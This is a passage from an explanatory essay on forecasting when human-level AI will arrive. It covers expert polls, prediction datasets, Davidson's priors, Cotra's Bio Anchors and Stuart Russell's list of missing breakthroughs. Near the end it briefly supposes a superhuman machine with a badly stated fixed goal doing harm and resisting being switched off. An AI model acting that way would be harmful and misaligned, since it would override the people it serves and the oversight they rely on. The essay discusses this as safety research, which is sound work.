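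Powell describes Michie's fondness for numerical forecasts as typical of an AI establishment whose projections were too optimistic, but the answers Michie collected do not fit that description well. Researchers could be hopeful about products and cautious about human-level AI at the same time. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked experts when various AI products would reach the market. Powell quotes their report of a "strong mood of optimism", but they began their abstract by calling machines "still remote" from human-level thought.

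The poll has limits as evidence. Michie does not seem to have asked researchers how confident they were. He also polled them sixteen years after Dartmouth, when they'd had plenty of time to be disappointed, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have said in 1960.

### Ninety-five collected dates

The claim that experts always expect human-level AI to be about 20 years away comes largely from a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise in a later paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had commissioned two people to search the online literature for predictions. They found 257 from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 included a timeline. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single median year and compared it with the year the prediction was made.

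More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. This pattern appeared in predictions by both experts and non-experts, and in those that had already failed. The predicted dates also varied widely and did not get closer together over the decades. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

This shows that experts disagreed with each other about as much as lay people did. Nobody can check whether the two groups were equally accurate until human-level AI arrives. The predicted date can keep receding even when forecasters reason well. Someone who thinks the missing discovery has a 3.4% chance of being made in any given year should always put her median about 20 years ahead, however long she has already waited. A sceptic may reply that 20 years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is close enough to be exciting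 and too far off for anyone to check soon. We can't tell from the receding dates alone which explanation is right.

AI Impacts edited and reanalysed the same collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* confirms part of the earlier analysis, since predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI similarly far ahead. It also supports Armstrong and Sotala's rejection of the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. Forecasters' ages had almost no correlation with how far away they predicted human-level AI to be.

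Predictions made before 1980 tended to give shorter waits than later ones. The reanalysis included only six of these early predictions, although Grace counts eleven in the collection. AI Impacts (2015) also found that people who make public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

For example, suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years and the other 80 expect it later or never. If half of the first group and only one in twenty of the second publish their views, a collector will find ten early predictions and four late ones, and will wrongly conclude that most of the field is optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote and cite Michie's poll in support of it.

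The way MIRI searched for predictions may have made the bias worse. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had close ties to the last two groups. One of its founders belonged to the futurist circle, and it had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Searchers with ties to ordinary machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions. AI Impacts reports that in 2015 AGI researchers expected human-level AI between about five and at least sixty years sooner than other AI researchers did.

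The collection also has few predictions from the years when researchers were most cautious. Only three individual predictions date from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The industry boomed in the 1980s as companies bought *expert systems*, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, but Muehlhauser found little sign that experts expected these to lead to human-level AI soon. Researchers who had learned from the failures of the 1960s mostly stopped giving dates, so their caution doesn't show up in a study of published dates.

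### What the failures imply for the next date

If human-level AI has not arrived, every prediction that it would arrive by now was wrong. That would be true whether it arrives next year or in four hundred years, so the number of failed predictions can't help anyone choose between the two. The seventy years since Dartmouth are some evidence that the problem was not easy, but they would be equally strong evidence if nobody had made a prediction.

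Chess is a useful comparison because the predicted event eventually happened. By 1990, people had been promising a champion program for more than three decades, and Simon's deadline had passed 23 years before. A sceptic who concluded from this record that no machine would beat the world champion in the next ten years would have been wrong, because Deep Blue did so in 1997.

The early failures discredit some ways of predicting a date. Simon's generation took a machine's success at one admired human skill as a sign that the rest would follow, and the Dartmouth organisers assumed that what is easy for people would be easy for machines. Anyone who now infers from a machine's success in mathematics that it will soon do everything else repeats the first mistake. The failures have much less bearing on forecasts based on other evidence, such as a measured trend across many kinds of work.

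Earlier predictions are also a reason to give wider ranges. Armstrong and colleagues cite psychological research which found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI have neither advantage. This applies as much to those who say "not this century" as to those who say "in 20 years", so it justifies widening a range at both ends, not just shifting it decades later. It may be reasonable to add about ten years to a prediction that someone volunteered in public, since AI Impacts found that such predictions were about that much earlier than survey answers, but nobody knows yet whether the surveys are closer to the truth.

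The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most successful early critic, attacked the field in 1965 without relying on missed dates for human-level AI. Simon's chess deadline was still two years away. Dreyfus noticed that AI projects tended to start with a success and lofty claims, then run into unexpected difficulties. He also argued that the programs of the time could not cope with ambiguous language or use context as people do. He had no background in AI, and he sometimes wrote as if he had shown what no digital computer could ever do, when his arguments applied only to the programming methods of the time. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the critique poor, judged it largely correct and "for roughly the right reasons".

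## How can a discovery that has not been made be given a date?

McCarthy held that nobody knows when someone will have a new idea. That is a good reason not to name a year, but people can still give probabilities. Someone who thinks ideas are missing usually has some notion of how many, and of how often researchers come up with one, and can work out a forecast from those two guesses.

### McCarthy's range as a forecast

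McCarthy attached no probabilities to his range of five to 500 years, so any distribution over it is an interpretation. The most natural one spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of time. Arrival between five and 50 years is then as likely as arrival between 50 and 500, because the wait grows tenfold in both cases. This distribution suits someone who is unsure whether to think in years, decades or centuries.

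On this reading, the midpoint of the range is √(5 × 500) = 50 years after 1977, or 2027. By the end of 2026, 49 years will have passed, which account for ln(49/5) ÷ ln(500/5), or about half, of the probability. The next ten years account for ln(59/49) ÷ ln(500/49), or about 8%, of the remaining probability.

Giving every year the same probability produces much lower figures. Only 9% of the total falls by the end of 2026, about 2% of the remainder falls in the next ten years, and the midpoint is in 2229. But this would mean that McCarthy, in 1977, saw a 91% chance that human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and someone that confident would hardly have mentioned five years.

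The logarithmic forecast also moves later as time passes. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the remaining range runs from 49 to 500 years after 1977, and its midpoint is √(49 × 500), or a little over 156 years, which falls in 2133. A person could therefore reasonably have given even odds in 1977 that it would arrive by 2027, and at the end of 2026 reasonably give even odds that it will arrive by 2133.

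The 8% depends heavily on the top of the range. It would be 4% if McCarthy had said 5,000 years, and 26% if he had said 100. Davidson (2021) argues in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that an even spread of either kind makes sense only if there is some reason to expect success by the end of the range. McCarthy never gave a reason for choosing 500 years, so the 8% fairly represents what he said but is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive.

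### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

McCarthy explained the wide range by saying that nobody knew how many discoveries were missing. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that researchers make breakthroughs at random times, on average one every ten years, though nobody has measured the actual rate. The chance that a given ten years pass without a breakthrough is then e⁻¹, or about 37%.

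If a single breakthrough is missing, the chance of getting it within ten years is 63%. If four are missing, as on Russell's list, and researchers can't start on one until they have the one before, they need four breakthroughs in a period when they would expect one. The chances of exactly zero, one, two and three breakthroughs are e⁻¹ multiplied by 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/6, which add up to 98%, so the chance of four or more is about 2%.

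The chance of solving all four problems within ten years rises to about 16% if four groups work on them independently and at the same time, each averaging one breakthrough every ten years. Each group has a 63% chance of succeeding in that time, and 0.63⁴ is about 0.16. Part of the improvement comes from having four groups instead of one.

| What is missing | Chance within ten years | Even odds after |
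|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 63% | 7 years |
| Four, pursued at once | 16% | 18 years |
| Four, one after another | 2% | 37 years |

Two people who agree about the pace of research can thus differ by a factor of about thirty in the probability they assign to general AI arriving in the next decade, because one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks four are missing and must be found in sequence.

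Waiting provides some evidence about how many breakthroughs are missing. Suppose a forecaster starts by thinking that one missing breakthrough and four in sequence are equally likely, and 20 years pass without human-level AI. The probability of a wait that long was 14% if one was missing and 86% if four were. She should now be about 86% sure that four were missing.

Her forecast for the next ten years hardly changes, from 33% at the start to 30% after the 20 years. She has become more pessimistic about how many breakthroughs are needed, but if the number is four, researchers have probably made one or two of them by now.

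This assumes that she can't see the intermediate breakthroughs and knows only that the finished machine has not appeared. If she knew there had been no breakthrough in 20 years, she would have no reason to move from even odds, because both theories made that equally improbable. She might well start to doubt the assumed rate of breakthroughs, though. If she had seen one breakthrough and machines were still far from the human level, she would have to give up the one-breakthrough theory, unless she thought engineers were still working out the consequences. People who regard the neural-network advances of the 2010s as a major breakthrough are roughly in this position, and supporters of scaling think the engineering is still unfinished.

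The results depend on three assumptions, of which the constant rate is probably the least realistic. The field has many more researchers than it had in 1977, and AI systems may themselves speed up discovery, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which would slow it down. The rate affects the forecast more when the chain of missing breakthroughs is longer. If the average rose to one breakthrough every five years, the chance of finding a single missing one within ten years would rise from 63% to 86%, while the chance of completing a chain of four would rise about sevenfold, from 2% to 14%.

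The four groups' results may not be independent. One good theory might solve several problems together, as McCarthy hoped when he told Nilsson that 20 areas of common sense might turn out to be only three. Or all four groups might be stuck for the same reason, perhaps because nobody understands how to represent knowledge that changes. Then if one group fails, the others probably will too.

The last assumption is that somebody knows how many breakthroughs are missing. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that one, two, three or four are needed in sequence gets a 25% chance of success within ten years. Almost two-thirds of that chance comes from the most optimistic case, in which only one is missing, so her near-term forecast depends mainly on how likely she considers that case. None of these figures includes the time it takes to turn the last idea into a working system, which can be long,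 as it was for convolutional networks.

### Seventy years without success

The arrival model needs a rate, and the only direct evidence for it is that researchers have been trying since 1956 and have not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this kind of evidence to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first day, every value of this chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

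His answer is called the *rule of succession*. After n attempts with the same result, the chance of the opposite result next time is 1/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record before counting begins. If each year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt at human-level AI, there have been 70 failures and the chance of success next year is 1/72. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. That leaves about a 12% chance of success within ten years.

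Davidson, who wrote his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), thinks this is too high. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The Dartmouth organisers did not promise anything like that. The rule ignores the common knowledge that ambitious research seldom succeeds at once. Davidson compares using it to guessing that a month-old building will stand for only another month, when most buildings last far longer.

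Davidson keeps Laplace's method but starts with a more sensible chance for the first year. In the version he mostly uses, if that chance is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*, a starting estimate that uses a little general knowledge but nothing about how AI works.

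He gets 1/300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He lists 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the fact that he picked successes. Data from AI Impacts suggest that a notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He considers that comparison the best documented but the least relevant, since proving a conjecture is not much like building a machine. He also checks that the same method would not predict an absurd number of other revolutionary technologies. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and says another person could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

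For the starting date, Davidson uses 1956 for most purposes but also tries 2000, because around then researchers could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. On that view, earlier failures are weak evidence about the chance of success now, since the machines of the time were too slow for any attempt to succeed. McCarthy thought the computers of 1977 were fast enough, so he would have had to count those failures. The failures since 1977 are therefore more discouraging on his view than for someone who blames slow computers.

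Davidson's formula gives these chances of success between 2027 and 2036, if nobody succeeds before then:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date matters a lot under Laplace's rule, but very little if the assumed initial chance of success is much lower. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries is not much surprised by 70 years of failure, so it hardly matters how many of those years she counts. For the same reason, Davidson rejects the argument that AGI must be remote because people have tried for so long without success. He finds that an estimate below about 5% for AGI by 2036 would have to rest mostly on the belief, before anyone began, that the problem was extremely hard.

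The definition of an attempt matters more. Counting each year as one attempt treats a year in which ten people work on a problem the same as a year in which 10,000 do. Davidson therefore also counts an attempt each time the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 1%. He estimates that this total has been growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so attempts at AGI have been unusually frequent. This raises his central estimate, as of 2020, of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If an attempt is instead a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, his estimate rises to 15%, because he expected that computing power to grow faster still.

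A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* suggests estimating when AGI will arrive by counting the people who take an interest in the question. If their number keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will become interested during the last doubling, so anyone who asks is probably near AGI's arrival. But the same argument applies to any fashionable project that has not yet succeeded, including those that will never succeed.

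Davidson combines the different ways of counting, allows a 10% chance that AGI can't be built, and estimates an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%. He thought a reader in 2021 might already be able to rule out AGI arriving by then.

He also considered the case where AGI requires several breakthroughs, either in any order or one after another. Success in the early decades then becomes very improbable, but after about 50 years the annual chances come within a factor of two of those in the simple version. This is because someone who knows only that the job is unfinished can't rule out that a single step remains, which is also why the 20-year forecast above didn't fall much. The agreement depends on both versions assigning the same chance of success in the first hundred years, and anyone who is sure that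 several steps remain should give lower figures.

The method treats research as a series of trials with the same chance of success, which it plainly isn't. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability that governs all the later ones. Davidson answers this kind of objection in an appendix, where he argues that his results depend mainly on the inputs and that other reasonable curves would change them by less than a factor of two. A more serious limitation, which he chose deliberately, is that he asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort the field was making and that it had not yet succeeded. That person has never seen a language model, so Davidson's figures are a starting point, and anyone who has used the systems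 of 2026 has a lot of evidence to add.

### Measuring computing power instead

Another approach replaces the unknown ideas with something measurable. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as *Bio Anchors*. She forecast the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treats computing power as the main obstacle to progress. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication.

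She first estimates how many operations it would take to train such a system. No one knows, so she takes several guesses from biology, the "anchors" of the title. The lowest is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Davidson, who borrows the idea, assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 30 years, which makes 10²⁴. The highest is all the computation in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution, which he says Cotra estimates at 10⁴¹. The guesses in between are based on training a network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra weights the guesses by how plausible she finds them and assigns 10% to the possibility that all are too low.

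Next she estimates how fast the supply will grow. Companies spend more on training each year, chips get cheaper, and researchers find methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying these three trends gives the growth of *effective compute*. She then calculates, for each year, the probability that the supply has caught up with the requirement. Her median was 2052, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

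In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why the original date now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. If the requirement were a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, steady growth would reach it in about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate.

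Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other. It came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't aim directly at a system nobody has built. Alexander explains the error by citing later findings that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones.

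When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's, the median moved to 2030. Given the model, this explains why the old date was too late. It is not evidence that 2030 is right, because it corrects only the growth rate and leaves the guess about the requirement unchanged.

Rose Hadshar, in a comparison for the Forecasting Research Institute, describes Cotra's model as giving the probability that the *computing power required* for transformative AI will be attainable by a given year. Similarly, someone in 1900 might have correctly predicted when engines would be light enough for an aeroplane, but would still have had to assume that somebody would know how to build the wings. If a needed idea comes later, the year when computing power suffices is only the earliest possible date for transformative AI.

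The lowest anchor is 10²⁴ operations, the brain's total over 30 years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* cites an estimate that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 was not human-level AI. Either the requirement is higher than this anchor suggests, or something other than computing power is missing, and the method provides no way to determine which.

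Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made a similar objection to Cotra's report but drew the opposite conclusion about dates. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expected a change of method too large to count as a gain in efficiency. He argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, so the true date should be earlier. This argument assumes that existing methods would eventually succeed. Someone who thinks they never would can't use the 2050s as a latest date, and would expect the need for a new idea to lengthen the wait.

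The two 2026 essays disagree about whether such a change has already occurred. Methods that let models spend longer working through a problem took off around 2024, but Alexander considers them too small to qualify and sees no other candidate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* regards them as just what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they brought large gains even though GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4. The increase between earlier generations had been a hundredfold. A commenter on that essay replies that the gain is limited because thinking time soon costs more than hiring a person. Either way, Cotra's calculation dealt with training and did not include this change.

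The essay also objects to averaging the anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor takes place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous activity has little obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that can handle tasks of hours to days, barely changes the date. The reply is that a method that gives an absurd number at one end is suspect in the middle too. There is no reason to think these estimates scatter around the truth, as they would need to for averaging to help in the usual way.

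Later forecasters have kept the growth calculation and looked for a better requirement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the original AI Futures forecasting model, which predicted when AI could replace a company's programmers, based the requirement on measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete. Cotra now works at METR, which makes these measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says her forecasts about software engineering from that January already seemed much too conservative. This is a second error in the same direction, though it appeared within weeks and concerned a much narrower ability.

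### A few large ideas or many small ones

The arrival model suits a few large discoveries, and Cotra's method suits steady progress from many small ones. This difference greatly affects how predictable the date is. Suppose 1,000 small innovations are missing and researchers make 20 a year at random moments. The average wait is 50 years, with a 90% chance of falling between 47 and 53, because lucky and unlucky years cancel out. If a single large idea is missing and such ideas come at random, once every 50 years on average, the average wait is also 50 years, but the 90% range runs from about three years to 150.

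McCarthy's refusal to give a date makes most sense if the missing ideas are few and large. If they are many and small, a forecaster can in principle measure how fast researchers find them and extrapolate, but she still has to know how many are needed in total.

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this online in 2008. Hanson's impression was that AI veterans mostly blamed slow progress on a shortage of small innovations, because they had seen how slowly these came and how many seemed necessary. He allowed that human abilities may also depend on a few big innovations, at least one of which our primate ancestors lacked. But researchers might already have all the big ones and still be short of small ones, in which case progress would look just as slow as they reported.

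Yudkowsky thought it very odd to suppose that researchers already had all the major insights, because people still seemed to him too confused for that. His main argument came from evolution. Evolution never selected human brains for inventing guns or space shuttles, yet humans invented both and gained a sudden, enormous advantage over other animals. He inferred that there are deep principles of intelligence that are useful everywhere once a brain has them. If progress consisted only of separate small improvements, each new skill would have had to evolve on its own. AI researchers in 2008 seemed to him to be where evolution was before humans, because they needed a lot of work to build each special-purpose system.

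The evolutionary argument is good evidence that a late change can have very large effects. It is weaker evidence that the change was a single idea because, as another participant pointed out, human brains also rest on hundreds of millions of years of earlier improvements in how animals perceive and model the world. Someone else gave computers and the atomic bomb as examples of sudden advances that became possible only after immense gradual work. If AI is like that, an observer may see decades of small steps and then a jump, and will be tempted to credit the whole jump to the last idea.

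The growth of effective compute since 2020 looks more like Hanson's picture, since methods have improved every year without waiting for a genius. But effective compute measures how efficiently developers can get results of a kind they already know how to get. It could keep rising smoothly for years without bringing developers any closer to an ability that nobody knows how to train, such as learning a job over several months.

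## Which breakthroughs did Stuart Russell say were missing?

Stuart Russell expects the missing ideas to be few and large. According to Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, he has taught at Berkeley for 40 years, and more than 1,500 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Since 2013 he has thought that the risk from superhuman AI may be the most important question facing humanity, so he has a practical reason to care when it arrives.

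In his 2022 essay, Russell argued that AI needs more than additional data and computing power. The language systems of the time processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, yet their understanding was brittle and often parrot-like. He concluded that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs in several areas and named three: understanding language, making decisions over long timescales, and using accumulated knowledge to learn more. He thought McCarthy's estimate still held because nobody can predict when such breakthroughs will come.

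The comparison with human readers shows that the systems learned far less from each page than a person does. It doesn't rule out that more pages would have been enough, because a system that learns less from each page can make up for it by reading more. Russell saw no fundamental obstacle to general-purpose AI, and he expected the money and talent entering the field to keep producing advances.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, had already made the case with a thought experiment. He imagined gathering the leading AI experts into one team with unlimited resources and asking them to build a human-level machine from the best existing ideas. In McCarthy's terms, this would be a Manhattan Project without the Einsteins, and Russell expected it to fail. The machine would not understand what was going on around it, foresee the results of its actions or know what people wanted. He thought researchers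 could identify the missing ideas by working out how such a machine would fail.

### Four missing abilities

In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about his book *Human Compatible*, Russell listed four abilities that machines still lacked: real understanding of language, control over their own thinking, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, and planning over long timescales. The book's third chapter covers the same four.

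Russell illustrates why language is difficult for machines with a question from a school test for nine-year-olds, which asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is best for a roller-skate race. A machine has to work out that people will wear the skates and race on the surface, and what "best" means for a race. The answer might change, he adds, if sadistic army trainers were planning the race. People get much of this knowledge by reading, but they also need it to read. A program that starts with too little misreads its first texts, learns falsehoods from them and then misreads even more. NELL, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 120 million beliefs from the web between 2010 and 2018. It rated only 3% of them as reliable, and people had to weed out the rest, including the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

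One of the breakthroughs Russell said were missing was control over one's own thinking. Someone who can't find her keys five minutes before her train leaves might go back over last night in her mind, check her coat or ring a neighbour who has a spare set, but she won't list every place where keys can be. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a simpler job because all its thinking was of one kind. Millions or billions of times before each move, it added a possible move to a tree of future moves and rated the resulting position. Russell guesses that Lee did at most a few thousand pieces of thinking per move, but of many kinds, such as dividing the board into separate fights or ruling out a whole class of moves. Nobody knew how to organise such a mixture in a machine. McCarthy also listed this gap, under self-awareness.

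The third ability is cumulative learning. A child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture, Russell told Woodson (2020), while machines needed thousands or millions of examples. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child has already spent years looking at animals, but it illustrates Russell's point that people use what they know to learn new things. Someone predicting traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge will consider the day of the week and the baseball schedule, and will ignore irrelevant information such as the masses of colliding black holes. In 2019, a person usually had to choose the relevant information for the machine.

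People also invent concepts and build on them. The physicists who detected gravitational waves in 2015 knew what signal to look for because they had calculated its shape from Einstein's theory, which depended on concepts developed over earlier centuries, such as mass and acceleration. Russell doubted that a network could make such a discovery from raw measurements alone.

### Planning a drive to work

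Russell considered planning over long timescales the most important of the four. AlphaGo can look 60 or more moves ahead, but he told getAbstract that driving to work involves tens of millions of commands to the muscles. Carroll reports in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* that Russell said 50 commands would take a robot only about a tenth of a second into the future. At that rate, a half-hour drive needs about 900,000 commands. That is 15,000 times as many as AlphaGo's 60 moves but well short of tens of millions, so his figures are rough.

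No planner can consider all these commands one by one. Suppose the drive takes ten million commands and the driver has only two options for each. The number of possible drives is then 2 to the power of ten million, which has about three million digits.

People manage by planning at several levels of abstraction. The driver decides to go to work, then to take the bridge, then to change lanes, and only then, without noticing it, how far to turn the wheel. If each step consists of ten steps at the level below, seven levels are enough for ten million (10⁷) commands. At any moment she needs only the next ten steps at each level, or 70 in all, and can leave the rest of the drive vague. With two options per step, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plans at each level, and about 7,000 altogether.

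This works only if the levels are well chosen. The driver can safely choose the bridge before thinking about steering, because almost any sensible steering will get her across it. "Press the pedals 4,000 times" would be a useless step in a plan, since its result depends on everything else she does.

Machines could already plan like this when people supplied the levels. Russell told Carroll about software that plans a factory's work for a month, down to some 600 million operations. The missing idea was how a machine could invent the levels itself. Engineers can train a robot to stand up by rewarding it when its head gets farther from the ground, but only because they already know what standing up is. Russell wanted a robot that starts with no information except that it can send currents to its motors, and discovers that standing up is a useful step towards walking, shaking hands and seeing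 over walls.

Most people don't meet this standard either. In the McKinsey interview, Russell points out that he did not invent taking the Metro or getting a PhD, but learned these steps from other people in a civilisation that had already produced them. A machine trained on human writing might inherit the same steps, and could plan a commute or a doctorate quite well without inventing anything. It would get stuck only where nobody has yet found the right steps, as often happens in scientific research.

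### How many ideas, and how long?

Russell's count of missing breakthroughs has varied. In his interview with Ford, the chapter *Stuart J. Russell* in *Architects of Intelligence*, he named two, in language and in long timescales, and added that many of the other building blocks for AGI had existed for decades. During the first COVID-19 lockdowns he told Carroll that there were about half a dozen. In *Human Compatible* he listed four and wrote that there might be more, "but not very many more".

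These lists were all open-ended, so they don't really contradict each other. But a forecast depends heavily on the number of missing breakthroughs, and that number depends on how one divides up the problem. For example, inventing a concept such as mass and inventing an action such as standing up look like much the same ability, so a single idea might supply both.

Russell expected a longer wait than most of his colleagues. In 2019 he estimated that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away, when surveys showed that most researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. His other remarks suggest a shorter wait. He told Ford that the missing breakthroughs were comparable in size to a dozen that researchers had made over the previous 60 years, or one every five years. At that pace, half a dozen would take 30 years on average, even if they came one after another. He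 also thought the pace was likely to be high, because so many able people were working on the problems.

Engineering may account for much of the difference. Russell described Deep Blue's victory as a demonstration of algorithms that were already 30 years old, and convolutional networks took about two decades to be put to use. If the last missing idea takes as long, the world will have decades of warning after its discovery.

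### Rutherford's speech and Szilard's walk

Russell's favourite story about breakthroughs suggests that they can come with much less warning. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in the London *Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

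In a chain reaction, a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and makes it release energy and more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. If each nucleus releases two neutrons that each hit another nucleus, the number of reactions doubles every round. After 80 rounds it reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Russell overstates the speed of the breakthrough when he writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than 24 hours. Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor in 1934, but he did not know of any nucleus that would behave as his scheme required. Physicists found one only after the discovery of fission in uranium in 1938, five years after Szilard's walk. The first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after the walk.

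The story is good evidence that an expert who says something will never happen can be proved wrong by the next morning. It is much weaker evidence about how long it takes to turn an idea into a working machine. It is also a single case, which Russell chose because it is dramatic, and there are plenty of cases from early AI in which optimists expected a breakthrough that did not come.

The delay could still be shorter in AI than it was in physics. Szilard's successors had to discover the right element and then produce enough pure material. A new learning method might need only computers that AI companies already own, in which case they could try it within weeks.

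### Why prepare without a date?

Russell argues that we should plan for general AI even though its arrival is unpredictable. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would land in 30 to 50 years, he says, nobody would think it sensible to wait and see. He also compares researchers who deny that AI will ever succeed to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff and assures his passengers that the petrol will run out first.

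Suppose it will take 30 years to learn how to control superhuman machines, and the machines are equally likely to arrive in any of the next 80 years. If work on control starts now, the chance that the machines arrive first is 30 in 80, or about 38%. If it starts in 20 years, the chance rises to 50 in 80, or about 63%, even though the arrival date is equally uncertain in both cases. Russell thought several breakthroughs were missing, so he was fairly confident that people had some time left, and he wanted them to use it to work on control.

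Nobody can test safeguards on a machine whose design depends on undiscovered ideas. Russell replies, in effect, that the main danger doesn't depend on the design. A very capable machine with a fixed goal will do harm if people have stated the goal badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell therefore wants researchers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask permission and let people switch them off. That principle could well still apply if the technology changes, but turning it into a working safeguard would depend on the details of the new design.

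### The expected return to logic and probability

In the 2022 essay, Russell also made a prediction that is easier to check. He thought that in the coming decade AI would probably swing away from *end-to-end deep learning*, in which one neural network learns everything between the raw input and the final output. Developers would return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, built on logic and probability, and would use deep learning mainly to interpret images and other raw data. In a self-driving car, for example, a neural network might identify a cyclist, and another part would work out what she is likely to do and which manoeuvre is safe. He acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed.

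Some of his reasons were practical. Deep learning needed huge amounts of data and often failed in unfamiliar situations, which might cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail. He told Woodson that a professional taxi driver drives for about 100 million seconds in ten years and shouldn't have a serious accident in that time. He doubted that a machine could become that reliable by imitating human drivers, because it would be unable to handle situations that were not in its examples. Engineers can inspect a modular system more easily, and can improve it by adding a fact instead of thousands of examples. Such a system can also use its existing knowledge to learn from a few cases.

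A more theoretical reason was that a neural network is a circuit, and circuits are a clumsy way to express general knowledge. A payroll program can state a rule once and apply it to every employee, but a circuit has to repeat the rule for each one. Russell told Ford that payroll software written as a circuit would be billions of pages long.

The swing had not happened by February 2026, by Russell's account. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026) summarises a podcast interview in which he was surprised that nearly everyone was still pursuing the same strategy, despite the trillions of dollars at stake. The decade he had in mind runs until about 2032, so he may still be right. His favourite recent success is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its designers built scientific knowledge into it. But in 2022 he had listed protein folding among the achievements of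 deep learning, so either side can use the example.

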